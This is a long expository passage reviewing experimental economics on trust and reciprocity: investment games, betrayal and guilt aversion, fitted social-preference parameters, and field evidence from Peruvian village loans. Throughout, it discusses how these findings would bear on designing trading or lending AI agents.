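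Johnson and Mislin also found that people in studies run in Africa send less than people in studies run in North America. In the earlier version of their paper, they also compared countries by income inequality and ethnic diversity. Countries that were one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between countries) on either measure had average trustworthiness about a third of a standard deviation lower, but neither measure was significantly related to the amount sent. These are national figures, and students at a prestigious university may not resemble their country as a whole.

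These data don't provide a single measure of human trust. A machine with $10 to risk would send $3.10 if its designer calibrated it to the study with the lowest result and $7.60 if he used the one with the highest, and both amounts would match real people's behavior. Averaging all the studies wouldn't solve this, because the average depends on how many experimenters happened to recruit students or pay every participant. It would be better to use studies whose rules resemble the machine's task. For a machine that both lends and borrows, for example, the closest data come from people who played both roles, and they return less than people who played only one.

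All of these figures describe single encounters. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, found that the partner's rate of return has by far the largest effect on how people's trust changes. Prior information about a partner could also affect participants' learning, but only if it concerned the partner's trustworthiness or morality. Whether the partner belonged to their own social group made no difference to how they learned from the partner's conduct. A machine that deals with the same person many times therefore needs a rule for updating its trust, and its starting level of trust probably matters less as the rounds go by.

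### Separating trust from generosity

A first mover may send money out of generosity as well as trust, so Cox tried to separate the two by having different groups of students at the University of Arizona play three games.

One group played the ordinary investment game. In the second group, first movers had the same choice, but second movers could not return anything, so any money sent was a gift. Economists call this a dictator game because only one player decides. In the third group, only the second movers decided. Each pair started with the amounts that a pair in the investment game had after the first mover's decision. For example, if that first mover had sent 5 dollars, the new pair started with 5 and 25 dollars, and the richer player could give the poorer one up to 15. Cox did not tell this group where the amounts came from, because the players might then have felt that they owed somebody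 a favour.

| Game | Pairs | First movers sent | Second movers gave back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players decide | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Only the first mover decides | 30 | $3.63 | nothing possible |
| Only the second mover decides | 32 | nothing possible | $2.06 |

The $3.63 cannot reflect any hope of return, so Cox attributes only the remaining $2.34 to trust. This means that about 60 per cent of what first movers sent in the investment game would have been a gift anyway. Of the money second movers returned, he attributes $2.06 to a general concern for the other player's payoff, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, and the other $2.88 to reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness.

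The evidence for trust is stronger than the evidence for reciprocity. In all three of Cox's statistical tests, the chance of seeing such a large difference in the amounts sent, if there were no real difference, is about 1 per cent. For the amounts returned, the chances are 2, 6 and 22 per cent in the three tests.

Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the three games online with people in the United States, the first attempt to repeat them outside a university. First movers again sent less when second movers could not return anything. But second movers who received the money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it. This is hard to reconcile with the binary game of McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, where removing the first mover's choice cut the rate of return by about half. Perhaps people respond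 more strongly to intentions when trust is all or nothing, but none of these studies shows this, and one of the results may be due to chance.

The role of generosity also changes with the form of the game. In a binary trust game by Cox and Deck, summarised by EconPort, 17 of 30 first movers trusted, and only 4 of those 17 got anything back. In a dictator version, 28 of 30 stopped. Generosity therefore accounts for most of the money sent in the investment game but very little of the trust in the binary one, probably because the investment game lets people give away 2 or 3 dollars, while the binary game doesn't allow small gifts.

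Cox's subtraction relies on people having the same preferences in all three games. One of his referees doubted this, arguing that the games might bring different norms of fairness to mind, so that people follow one rule of thumb for gifts and another for investments. This is close to Smith and Wilson's view that people follow rules suited to the circumstances. If the referee is right, the $3.63 that people gave in one game is not part of the $5.97 they sent in another. Cox left the question to later work.

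Another referee noted that a first mover might send less money in the investment game because he would feel betrayed if nothing came back, a sense of betrayal he could not feel over a gift. The $2.34 would then understate the effect of trust. Cox accepted this and pointed out that it would make his test harder to pass.

The method also yields only averages, which limits its use for building an agent. It cannot show whether some first movers are generous and others hope for a return, or whether most have both motives. Having the same people play all three games would answer this, but Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj rejected that design in *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior* because people behave differently when they make more than one decision.

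Their own experiment, in Amsterdam, extended the method to a game where players can also take money. The first mover could send up to 10 euros, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 5 from the second mover. The second mover could then give money back or pay 1 euro to take 3 from the first mover. A first mover might therefore send money out of fear that the second mover would otherwise take some of his. The experiment found evidence that players trusted and returned kindness, but no significant evidence of fear or revenge. An agent with one parameter for reciprocating both kindness and injury would therefore have modeled these players poorly.

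### Betrayal aversion

Setting generosity aside, trusting someone with money looks much like placing a bet. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) examined whether the two differ. They suspected that people dislike losing money to betrayal more than to bad luck.

In one trust game, the first mover could choose a safe option that gave both players 10 dollars, or he could trust the second mover. If he trusted her, she chose between 15 dollars each and a split of 8 for him and 22 for her. A second version had the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome instead of the second mover. A third version also used the urn but had no second person.

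Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk. The researchers had fixed the actual probability without revealing it. If it was at least as high as a person's answer, that person took the gamble, and otherwise they received the safe 10 dollars. People's answers could not change the probability, so they had nothing to gain from answering dishonestly. In the trust game, the probability was the share of second movers who had chosen the equal split, which was 29 per cent. The researchers used the same probability for the urn.

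Someone who cares only about average winnings should ask for a 2/7 chance, or about 29 per cent, because the gamble then averages 10 dollars. People asked for 37 per cent when an urn decided only their own payoff, and 32 per cent when it also decided another person's. They asked for 54 per cent when a second mover decided the outcome instead of the urn.

To see what this means, let *U* be the score that a person gives to an outcome. He is indifferent when the probability he asks for is

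$$p = \frac{U(\text{safe}) - U(\text{bad})}{U(\text{good}) - U(\text{bad})}$$

so a worse score for the bad outcome raises *p*. Bohnet and Zeckhauser do not turn the difference into money, but the formula makes it possible. If a person scores the safe and good outcomes at 10 and 15, an answer of 32 per cent implies that the bad outcome is worth $7.65 to him, and an answer of 54 per cent implies $4.13. On these averages, betrayal costs about $3.50 more than bad luck with the same payoffs.

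In Smith and Wilson's binary game, a first mover needs a two-thirds chance of return to justify trusting. A betrayal cost of $3.50 would raise that threshold to 73 per cent, which is above the return rate in their pooled data, so betrayal aversion of this size would be enough to make him stop.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found in *Betrayal Aversion* the same reluctance to depend on a person rather than on chance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Aimone and Houser were concerned that other causes, such as a general dislike of losses, could explain part of the earlier differences, so they held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied how the uncertainty was resolved. They still found a substantial effect.

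Other experiments found the opposite. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012) let people choose between a certain 5 dollars and a chance of winning 10, and told them the odds. At 46 per cent, the gamble pays less on average than the certain 5 dollars, yet significantly more people took it when another person decided the outcome than when a lottery did. Raising the odds to 80 per cent changed people's choices less when a person decided.

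*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) then reports two studies with 841 participants in total. The researchers varied the payoffs and made sure people judged the odds to be the same in the trust game and the lottery. Neither study showed any betrayal aversion, and again people risked more on a person than on the lottery. Fetchenhauer and colleagues think people feel uneasy about showing distrust, and so trust even when they are sceptical. They call this principled trustfulness.

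Part of the disagreement may come from how experimenters measure betrayal aversion. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people state lower minimum probabilities when their prospects are worse. If participants in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study expected better odds from people than from the urn, they might have required a higher probability from people even if they did not mind betrayal. The method may also have made distrust easier, because naming a high figure does not mean rejecting anyone in particular. Choosing directly whether to trust a partner is more personal, which would fit the later results.

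People may hesitate to trust others because they dislike betrayal, or only because they dislike not knowing the odds. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, measured people's attitudes to unknown odds about other people and concluded that these could explain their findings without betrayal aversion. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, accounted for such attitudes and for participants' beliefs, and still found that people trusted a human less than a machine that copied human choices at the same rates. If they are right, people will trust a machine more than a human even when both return money equally often.

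The experiments therefore disagree about whether people trust others more or less than the odds warrant, and a designer cannot settle this by taking an average. It is also unclear whether a machine should copy betrayal aversion at all. An agent with a $3.50 betrayal cost would turn down profitable deals to spare its owner a bad feeling. That makes sense if she would mind being cheated, but she may well mind less when it happens to her software.

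### Promises and guilt

Outside the laboratory, people can usually talk before they decide. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* describes an experiment that adds non-binding messages to the investment game. In theory, these messages should not affect the choices of selfish players, because the second mover would promise anything and then keep the money, and a first mover who knew this would ignore the promise.

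Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) proposed guilt aversion as a reason why promises could work anyway. A guilt-averse person dislikes giving others less than she believes they expected. In the binary game with payoffs of 15 and 25 for returning and nothing and 40 for keeping, suppose that she thinks the first mover put the chance of return at *t*. He then expected 15*t* dollars on average, and if she keeps the money he gets nothing. Her score for keeping is

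$$U(\text{keep}) = 40 - g \times 15t$$

where *g* is her sensitivity to guilt. Returning gives her 25 and no guilt, because he gets at least what he expected. She therefore returns the money if *g* times *t* is greater than 1.

Suppose a second mover has *g* = 1.2. If she thinks the first mover gave her a 70 per cent chance of returning the money, the product is 0.84 and she keeps it. If she has promised to return it and thinks he is now 95 per cent sure she will, the product is 1.14 and she returns it. The promise changes what she does without changing the payoffs or her values. A designer who knew only how often she returned money without messages could not predict this.

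Guilt aversion could also explain why second movers returned less when the first mover had no choice. A self-interested first mover trusts only if he thinks return is likely, so the second mover can infer from his choice that he expects something back. When the rules force him to continue, she learns nothing about his expectations. Reciprocity also predicts lower returns in this case, because he has done her no favour.

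A simpler explanation for promise-keeping than guilt is that people value keeping their word, whatever the other person expects. An experimenter could distinguish the two by switching partners after the messages are sent, so that a second mover faces someone who received a promise from a different second mover. She should honour that promise as readily as her own if guilt motivates her, because her new partner expects the same amount, but less readily if she cares about keeping her own word.

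The difference matters for machines because a guilt-averse agent would behave worst towards people who already distrust machines. The second mover in the example treats people better the more they expect from her, and keeps the money of anyone who expected little. A guilt-averse agent could also avoid guilt by warning people not to rely on it and then keeping their money. An agent that valued keeping its word would have neither fault, but this value wouldn't help people to whom it had promised nothing.

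### What an agent needs when the rules change

Suppose a designer wants an agent to send $5.97 on average as first mover, like the people in Cox's investment game. The designer could program it to send that amount regardless of the rules, make it generous enough to send that much even if it expected nothing back, or make it selfish but optimistic about how much second movers will return. All of these agents would pass a test of the average amount sent in the original game.

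When the second mover cannot return money, the fixed agent and the generous agent still send $5.97, and the selfish agent sends nothing. People sent $3.63. To match people's behavior in both games, an agent needs some concern for the other player's payoff and a separate belief about how much she will return, and it must disregard that belief when she cannot return anything.

An AI agent's belief about whether people will return money has to come from evidence about the people it is dealing with. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, found that trustworthy people trust more because they believe others are like themselves. A person has some basis for assuming that strangers resemble her, but an agent programmed to return money every time does not, and it would expect far too much from people if it made the same assumption.

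Wang and colleagues' estimate of about zero for the value of trusting could reflect generosity and fear of betrayal that offset each other, rather than the absence of both. If first movers had a betrayal cost of $3.50 and faced a one-third chance of betrayal, the value of trusting would fall by a little over a dollar. Generosity worth the same amount would cancel that reduction, and the estimate would still be zero. If a draw from an urn replaced the second mover's choice, the betrayal cost would disappear and these first movers would trust more often, while an agent with a value of zero would trust as often as before.

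As a second mover, the agent would need to care about the other player's payoff, and probably to respond to whether that player chose to trust it and to what it had promised them. The evidence is weakest on how strong those two responses should be. Cox's results suggest that more than half of what people return depends on the first mover's choice, but Drucker and colleagues, working online, could not confirm that any of it does. An agent built on Cox's figures would return less than half as much when the money reached it by some route other than a person's decision, such as an automatic payment. To choose between an agent with this difference and one without it, a designer would need to test both with the people the agent will meet.

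## Fitting utility parameters to individual players

To treat people roughly as other people do, an agent needs a number for how much weight to give their payoff, and perhaps another for how much more weight to give it once they have chosen to trust the agent. Economists estimate these numbers by finding the utility parameters and the λ that make the observed choices most likely. For a single game with one added term, this takes only a few lines of algebra.

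### Why one game is not enough

Of the 46 second movers in Smith and Wilson's pooled data, 31 returned money. Suppose that K₂ counts only when a second mover actually returns money, which avoids the main fault in the equilibrium estimate of 7 dollars. Returning is then worth 25 + K₂ to her and keeping is worth 40. Under the logit rule, the odds that she returns are

$$\frac{P(\text{return})}{P(\text{keep})} = e^{\lambda (K_2 - 15)}$$

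The observed odds are 31 to 15, so

$$\lambda (K_2 - 15) = \ln(31/15) \approx 0.73$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. If λ is 0.1, K₂ is 22.3 dollars, and if λ is 1, K₂ is 15.7 dollars. Both pairs of values reproduce the 31 returns exactly, but they lead to very different predictions for other games. If returning cost 20 dollars instead of 15, the first pair implies that 56 per cent of second movers would return money, and the second pair implies about 1 per cent. Economists call this an identification problem, and it also arose with the selfish but careless second mover.

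In principle, a second game with a different cost makes it possible to estimate both λ and K₂. If keeping gains the second mover only 5 dollars in that game, and 85 per cent return money, then λ(K₂ − 5) = ln(85/15) ≈ 1.73. Subtracting the first equation from this one leaves 10λ ≈ 1.01, so λ is about 0.10 and K₂ is about 22 dollars.

Real data can give implausible estimates. In Smith and Wilson's game where returning money also cost 5 dollars, the return rate was 65 per cent, no higher than in the game where returning cost more. Using 65 instead of 85 per cent gives a λ of about −0.01 and a K₂ of about −50 dollars. These values would mean that players strongly dislike returning money and tend to choose the option they like least. The samples are too small for these estimates to be reliable.

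Even the invented game would give only a rough answer. With 46 second movers in each game, the 95 per cent interval for λ would run from about 0 to 0.2, and if λ is near 0, K₂ could be almost any size.

The calculation also treats all 46 people as equally undecided, although 31 who always return money and 15 who never do would produce the same odds. To tell noise from differences between people, an experimenter needs many choices from each person, at many prices.

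### Inequality aversion

K₂ attaches a value to an act. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation*, proposed instead that people dislike unequal outcomes. Their utility function is

$$U = \text{own} - \alpha \max(\text{other} - \text{own},\, 0) - \beta \max(\text{own} - \text{other},\, 0)$$

where α measures how much a player minds having less than the other and β how much she minds having more.

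The second mover in Smith and Wilson's game is ahead whatever she does, so α drops out. If she returns money she has 25 dollars and a lead of 10, and if she keeps it she has 40 dollars and a lead of 40. She returns only if

$$25 - 10\beta > 40 - 40\beta, \quad \text{that is, if } \beta > 0.5$$

She gives up 15 dollars to shrink her lead by 30, so removing each dollar of that lead must be worth more than 50 cents to her.

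Fehr and Schmidt published a distribution of β that they chose largely to fit ultimatum games, in which 30 per cent of people have a β of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25, and 40 per cent have 0.6. About 40 per cent of second movers, or 18 out of 46, should therefore return money, but 31 did. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and noisy choice does not explain it either. If people with these values of β follow the logit rule, at most 50 per cent would return money, and only if everyone chose at random.

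The likely explanation is that the formula has no term for reciprocity. It scores only the final payoffs, so its result is the same whether or not the first mover chose to trust. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith's experiment allows a rough check. In that game, returning money costs the second mover 5 dollars and removes her lead of 15 dollars, so she returns it if her β is above one third. The same 40 per cent of people have a β above that threshold. This share is close to the 33 per cent who returned money when the first mover had no choice, and far below the 65 per cent who did when he had chosen to trust. The pattern fits a population in which some people would share with anyone and others share only with someone who took a risk on them. But Cox and Deck's results suggest that being watched may also explain part of the gap.

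### Preference types and a test on new trust games

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk estimated inequality and reciprocity terms together in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018). They had students at two universities in Zurich make 117 choices in one session and the same 117 again three months later. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money between the student and an anonymous partner. The researchers varied the price of helping or harming the partner between choices, so that the point at which a student stopped helping would show how much weight she gave to the partner's payoff.

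In 39 of the choices, nobody had acted before her. In the other 78, she decided what to do if the partner had given up a fixed division of the money to let her choose. For example, he might give up 550 points for her and 530 for himself. She can then take 1050 and leave him 270, or take 690 and leave him 390. Both options give her more and him less than the division he gave up, so his move is kind. If she is more generous here than in the same choice without a prior move, the difference measures reciprocity.

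Bruhin and colleagues write her utility as

$$U = (1 - w) \times \text{own} + w \times \text{other}$$

The weight *w* equals α when she is behind and β when she is ahead. A kind act by the partner adds γ to *w*, and an unkind act adds δ. This β works like Fehr and Schmidt's, but α has the opposite sign, so a positive α here means that she wants to help someone who has more than she does.

Of 174 students who came to both sessions, the researchers dropped 14 whose choices were too inconsistent to fit. For the other 160 they used a finite mixture model. It assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own parameters, and it estimates the parameters, the size of each group and the probability that a given person belongs to each. The researchers did not decide beforehand what the groups would be like. Three groups gave the cleanest sorting of people, while the parameters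 of models with two or four groups changed significantly between the sessions. The estimates from the second session were:

| | Strong altruists | Moderate altruists | Behindness averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| α (weight when behind) | 0.193 | 0.061 | −0.328 |
| β (weight when ahead) | 0.494 | 0.095 | −0.048 |
| γ (added after a kind act) | 0.099 | −0.005 | −0.028 |
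| δ (added after an unkind act) | −0.082 | −0.019 | −0.015 |

For the behindness-averse group, only α differs reliably from zero. These students would pay to reduce the income of someone who has more than they do, but otherwise look selfish. Moderate altruists help when it costs them little. A strong altruist who is ahead would pay up to β/(1 − β) dollars to give her partner a dollar, which is 86 cents on the first session's estimates and 98 cents on the second's.

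Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish group, although their simulations indicated that their method would have detected one if it had existed. They suspect that earlier studies counted moderate altruists as selfish because the experiments offered too few cheap ways to help.

In Smith and Wilson's game, a second mover returns money if β + γ is above 0.5. The sum is 0.59 for strong altruists and below 0.1 for everyone else. Leaving noise aside, 36 per cent of these students should return money, which is again far below the 67 per cent in the pooled data. Bruhin and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to the whole sample, which gave a β + γ of 0.27. An agent with these average parameters would always keep the money, so it would be less trustworthy than the students as a group, about a third of whom would return it.

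In the second session the students also played ten trust games as second movers, which the researchers left out of the fitting. If the first mover did not trust, both players received 600 points. If the first mover trusted, the student could keep 1200 points and leave the first mover nothing, or give the first mover 900 by giving up an amount that rose from 0 to 900 points over the ten games. By the table's numbers, a strong altruist should return points until the cost reaches about 880, and a moderate altruist until it reaches about 90. A behindness-averse student should never return any, except by mistake.

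Personality, cognitive ability and demographic facts together explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in returning. Adding the prediction for each student's type raised this to 34.9 per cent. This increase somewhat overstates how much the differences between types explain. The predictions account for how much returning cost in each game and the other measures do not, so part of the increase comes from including that cost and would appear even if all students were alike.

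In a fairer comparison, predictions from parameters fitted to each student separately explained 34.3 per cent, no better than the three types, although they used 640 preference parameters instead of 12. A designer who wants an agent to act like its owner may therefore do about as well by identifying the owner's type as by fitting parameters to the owner individually. The sorting isn't perfect, since only 76 per cent of students, and fewer than half of those first classed as behindness averse, fell into the same type in both sessions.

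The predictions also consistently understated reciprocity. Moderate altruists and behindness-averse students returned money much more often than their parameters implied when the cost was low to medium. In two other games where students could reward or punish a partner, both groups of altruists punished unkind choices, though their parameters implied that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues think reciprocity depends on how kind or hostile an act seems, and that trusting someone looks clearly kind, while giving up a division of points may not. If so, no single value of γ applies across games. γ was also the least stable of the preference parameters, and for the average person it fell from 0.072 to 0.029 in three months.

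### Kantian morality as a weight

Wang and colleagues' K is not the only way to put Kant into a utility function. Alger and Weibull proposed one in which a person asks what she would earn if the other player followed the same strategy as she does. They call such a person *homo moralis*. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, combined this idea with inequality aversion:

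$$u(x, y) = (1 - \kappa)\,\pi(x, y) - \alpha\,[\text{expected shortfall}] - \beta\,[\text{expected lead}] + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here *x* is the player's own strategy, *y* is the strategy she expects from her partner, and π is her expected payoff. In the final term, κ (kappa) is the weight she gives to what she would earn if both of them used *x*. With κ = 0 and positive α and β, the utility function is Fehr and Schmidt's.

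The imagined payoff makes sense only if the strategy covers both roles, because a first mover cannot copy a second mover. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore told each participant that she was equally likely to play either role, and asked what she would do in each.

In one of their trust games, both players get 30 points if the first mover does not invest. If he invests and the second mover gives back, both get 70. If she keeps, she gets 80 and he gets 20. Consider someone who would invest as first mover, expects her partner to invest, and has α and β of zero. Giving back costs her 10 points in the role of second mover. If both players follow a strategy of giving back, they earn 140 points together instead of 100. She gives back if

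$$-10(1 - \kappa) + 40\kappa > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \kappa > 0.2$$

This assumes she values every point equally. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, both terms grow tenfold and the threshold stays at 0.2. κ therefore avoids one weakness of a K measured in dollars, which stops working once the stakes exceed it.

The same formula gives an odd result in Smith and Wilson's game. Because the second mover's choice leaves the total at 40 dollars, a person equally likely to be in either role would average 20 dollars whether everyone returned money or everyone kept it. The Kantian term is therefore the same either way, while the selfish term is higher for keeping, so a risk-neutral *homo moralis* keeps the money at any κ below 1. Yet if his κ is above one third, he will trust as first mover even when he is certain that the other player will keep everything, because trusting doubles the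 total. Risk aversion makes returning money more attractive, since a risk-averse person would prefer a rule that pays 15 or 25 dollars to one that pays nothing or 40. Still, anyone who builds this utility function into an agent, as some researchers have tried to do by fine-tuning language models, should know that it rewards creating wealth but is neutral about sharing it.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated the parameters from 136 people in Tilburg, who played six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. They also asked what each participant expected others to do and paid for accurate answers. Without these expectations, they could not tell whether a first mover invests because he expects a return or because he thinks investing is right.

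They used these games because a dictator game cannot distinguish Kantian morality from altruism. If the experimenter triples each dollar given, an altruist gives when β/(1 − β) exceeds one third, and a *homo moralis* gives when κ exceeds one third. Someone with a β of 0.3 and someone with a κ of 0.4 would both give everything. Some of what Bruhin and colleagues measured as altruism could therefore be Kantian concern.

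The 2021 draft reports results for 109 participants, leaving out 27 whose estimates were implausibly large. For the average participant κ was 0.21, but the value depends heavily on assumptions about risk and beliefs:

| Assumption about participants | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse, with the beliefs they stated | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Neutral towards risk, with the beliefs they stated | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
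| Risk averse, with correct beliefs about others | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.36 |

The same choices can thus come from someone who dislikes being ahead, enjoys it, or does not care. Van Leeuwen and Alger prefer the risk-averse version to the risk-neutral one because it fits the choices better and most participants avoided risk in a separate lottery task. A designer who copied only κ from one of these rows, without the assumptions behind it, would get an agent that behaves like none of the participants.

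The draft's two-type model classes 62 per cent of participants as mildly averse to inequality in either direction and 38 per cent as spiteful, meaning that they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. Both types have a κ of about 0.2. When the researchers assumed risk neutrality, the spiteful type's β rose from −0.31 to 0, so it no longer enjoyed being ahead. The published version, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), no longer mentions spite in its summary. It reports two or three types, all of which combine a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, being behind, or both.

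The evidence for including κ in the model is moderately good. In the draft, adding κ improved the fit significantly for 21 of the 109 participants, about as many as adding α or β did. A model of pure self-interest scored best for 37 people, and a model containing κ for 34, on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. With only 18 games per person, such a criterion tends to favour simple models, so the 37 are not necessarily selfish.

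### Ten rounds with the same partner

All these parameters come from single encounters. When the same two people play repeatedly, utility parameters alone no longer explain the choice.

Suppose two people play Smith and Wilson's game twice, and the first mover will trust again only if he gets money back the first time. A selfish second mover who considers only the current round keeps 40 dollars, then gets 10 when the first mover stops trusting her, for a total of 50. One who looks a round ahead returns money first, earning 25, and then keeps 40, for a total of 65. In the first round, she is indistinguishable from someone who dislikes earning more than the other player.

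*Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (Ray, King-Casas, Montague and Dayan, 2008) presents a model of a ten-round investment game and uses it to classify 200 players. Each player in the model has a utility function like Fehr and Schmidt's. Ray and colleagues call the weight on being ahead "guilt", a term that Charness and Dufwenberg use in a different sense. A player doesn't know how guilt-prone the partner is, so he starts with a belief and revises it after every round. Players also differ in how far they reason about each other's reasoning, for example whether a first mover considers that the second mover is forming an opinion of him. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) adds a parameter for the number of rounds a player plans ahead. Hula and colleagues also developed a faster way to compute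 the model so that they could fit it to people's choices.

The parameters interact. Say a first mover believes that half of all second movers are guilt-prone and return money 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are selfish and return it 30 per cent of the time. After one return, Bayes' rule raises the probability that his partner is guilt-prone from 50 to 75 per cent:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

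Suppose an investor in a repeated trust game thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his partner is selfish, and expects unselfish partners to return money 90 per cent of the time in early rounds. If he thinks selfish partners plan ahead and return money just as often, he learns nothing from a return, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. How much he trusts in the next round therefore depends on how far ahead he thinks selfish people look. A researcher who ignored planning would mistake his caution for pessimism about people or a dislike of risk.

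The last round helps to separate guilt from planning, because players have no later rounds to plan for. But each pair plays only one last round, so it provides little evidence about any one person. These models also have more parameters per player than single-round models. Both factors make the identification problem harder, even though each person makes ten decisions.

Such a model could supply the rule an agent needs for updating its trust in a customer it deals with repeatedly. Designers seem to have little reason to copy the human planning horizon into the agent's behavior, since a short horizon is a limitation rather than a value anyone holds. But the agent might need to estimate the customer's horizon to judge whether she is honest or merely patient.

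### Whether parameters carry over

A parameter that describes a person should apply to her across different games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this for inequality aversion by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. The parameters predicted average behaviour reasonably well, but individual behaviour less well.

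The two results are compatible. Suppose 40 out of 100 people have a β above 0.5 in one game, and 40 of the same 100 return money in another. The averages match exactly, but if the two groups overlap only by chance, about 16 people belong to both, and knowing someone's β doesn't help predict whether she will return money. Calibrating a machine to act as people in general do requires only that the averages carry over between games, but if it acts for a particular owner, her own parameters must carry over too.

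Bruhin and colleagues' results are more encouraging about individuals, possibly because they had 117 choices from each person, enough to average out much of the noise. Their ten trust games were also fairly similar to the choices used for fitting, with two options, the same students and the same kind of payoffs.

Applying these estimates to other people is riskier. Bruhin and colleagues found almost nobody who disliked both being ahead of the other player and being behind, but they cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel in which about two thirds did. The difference may come from comparing students with a broader population, or from the available choices, since Bruhin and colleagues never included an equal split. They mention an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller in which 71 per cent of proposers in an ultimatum game chose to split 20 equally when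 the alternative was 17 for themselves and 3 for the other player. When the closest option to an equal split was 9 for themselves and 11 for the other player, only 33 per cent chose it. A weight estimated from choices without an equal split may therefore mislead an agent that can offer one.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a way to measure such losses. They fit a model to data from some domains, such as experiments with particular groups of people, and measure its error on a new domain. They define transfer deterioration as that error divided by the error the same model would make if fitted to the new domain. A value of 1 means that reusing the old parameters loses nothing, and a value of 3 means that it triples the error. By repeating this for many splits of the data, they get a range that should contain the error on the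 next domain with a known probability.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, which assume no theory of choice, on choices between lotteries and sure amounts of money. The machine-learning methods usually predicted slightly better within a single group of participants but were less reliable across groups. Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error on a new group by the lowest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted to that group directly. This ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, a standard model of choice under risk, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

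The machine-learning methods did worse mainly because different groups had faced different lotteries. Among groups that had faced the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. This suggests that a designer has more reason to use a utility function when the agent will meet payoffs that the original players never saw, and less when only the people change. But the lotteries involve no other player, so they do not test the parameters that seem most fragile in trust games, such as γ. An upper figure of 2.62 means that even a good economic model can do much worse on a new group than a model fitted to that group.

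The basic version of the method also assumes that the new domain and the old ones are random draws from the same population. Andrews and colleagues give a modified version for cases where this assumption fails. A designer could apply the method to existing trust games by fitting a model to all but one and predicting the results of the one left out. But all of those games would be between people, so the designer would also need some games in which one player is a machine.

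## Field and survey evidence on whether the measures hold outside the laboratory

Every test of transfer described so far compares one laboratory game with another. An agent that lends or sells will deal with people who have debts and reputations, so its designer also needs to know whether people who return money in a game repay what they owe elsewhere. Several researchers have checked this by having people play a game and then following what they did outside it.

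### Loan repayment in Peru

*Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (Karlan, 2005) studied members of FINCA, a non-profit village bank in Peru that lends to groups of about 30 poor women. Each woman has her own four-month loan, but the group is responsible for repaying all the loans, and members' savings serve as collateral.

Members played an investment game in 397 pairs. Each member had three coins, worth roughly half a day's income, and the multiplier was two instead of three. Partners could see each other but not talk. A year later, Karlan collected the bank's records.

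Second movers who had returned more were less likely to default and saved more. A woman who returned half of what she received was about 6 percentage points less likely to have left the programme over default or discipline than one who returned a quarter. About 25 per cent of all members left for those reasons. The link held when Karlan controlled for education, age, ties to the group and answers to survey questions about trust.

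The share a woman returned is still a weak guide to the amount she later left unpaid. Karlan does not report a correlation between the two, but his estimates and their standard errors imply one of very roughly 0.13 in absolute size, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between women in the amount unpaid.

First movers who passed more coins, by contrast, saved less and were more likely to drop out. The voluntary savings of those who passed all three coins were lower than those of women who passed none, by about 70 per cent of average savings. Members lose savings when others in the group default, so if passing coins measured trust, the women who passed more should have saved more.

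First movers got back only about 85 cents for each dollar they passed, so Karlan suspects that they were gambling or could not recognise a bad investment. Other details fit the gambling explanation. Cautious members, who kept more in savings than they owed, passed about 10 percentage points less of their money. Many first movers said "Voy a jugar" ("I am going to play") as they handed over their coins. A designer who treated the amount sent as trust could therefore give an agent a preference for gambling.

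The second movers' results are also incomplete, because ninety of them received nothing and so had nothing to return. These may include the women whom others had most reason to distrust. About three quarters of the pairs belonged to the same lending group, so a woman might return coins because she would see her partner at the next weekly meeting, and repay her loan for the same reason. Women who lived further from the rest of their group returned less, which Karlan thinks could reflect a weaker fear of reprisal.

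Karlan checked whether the game predicted repayment better when the partners shared a group, to separate character from fear of reprisal. It did not, and he writes that the main association stays significant. His table is less clear for second movers, where only the association with the amount in default stays significant, at the 10 per cent level, while those with dropping out and saving lose significance. The estimate for dropping out hardly changes, so this test probably has too little data to distinguish the two explanations.

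### Survey answers about trust

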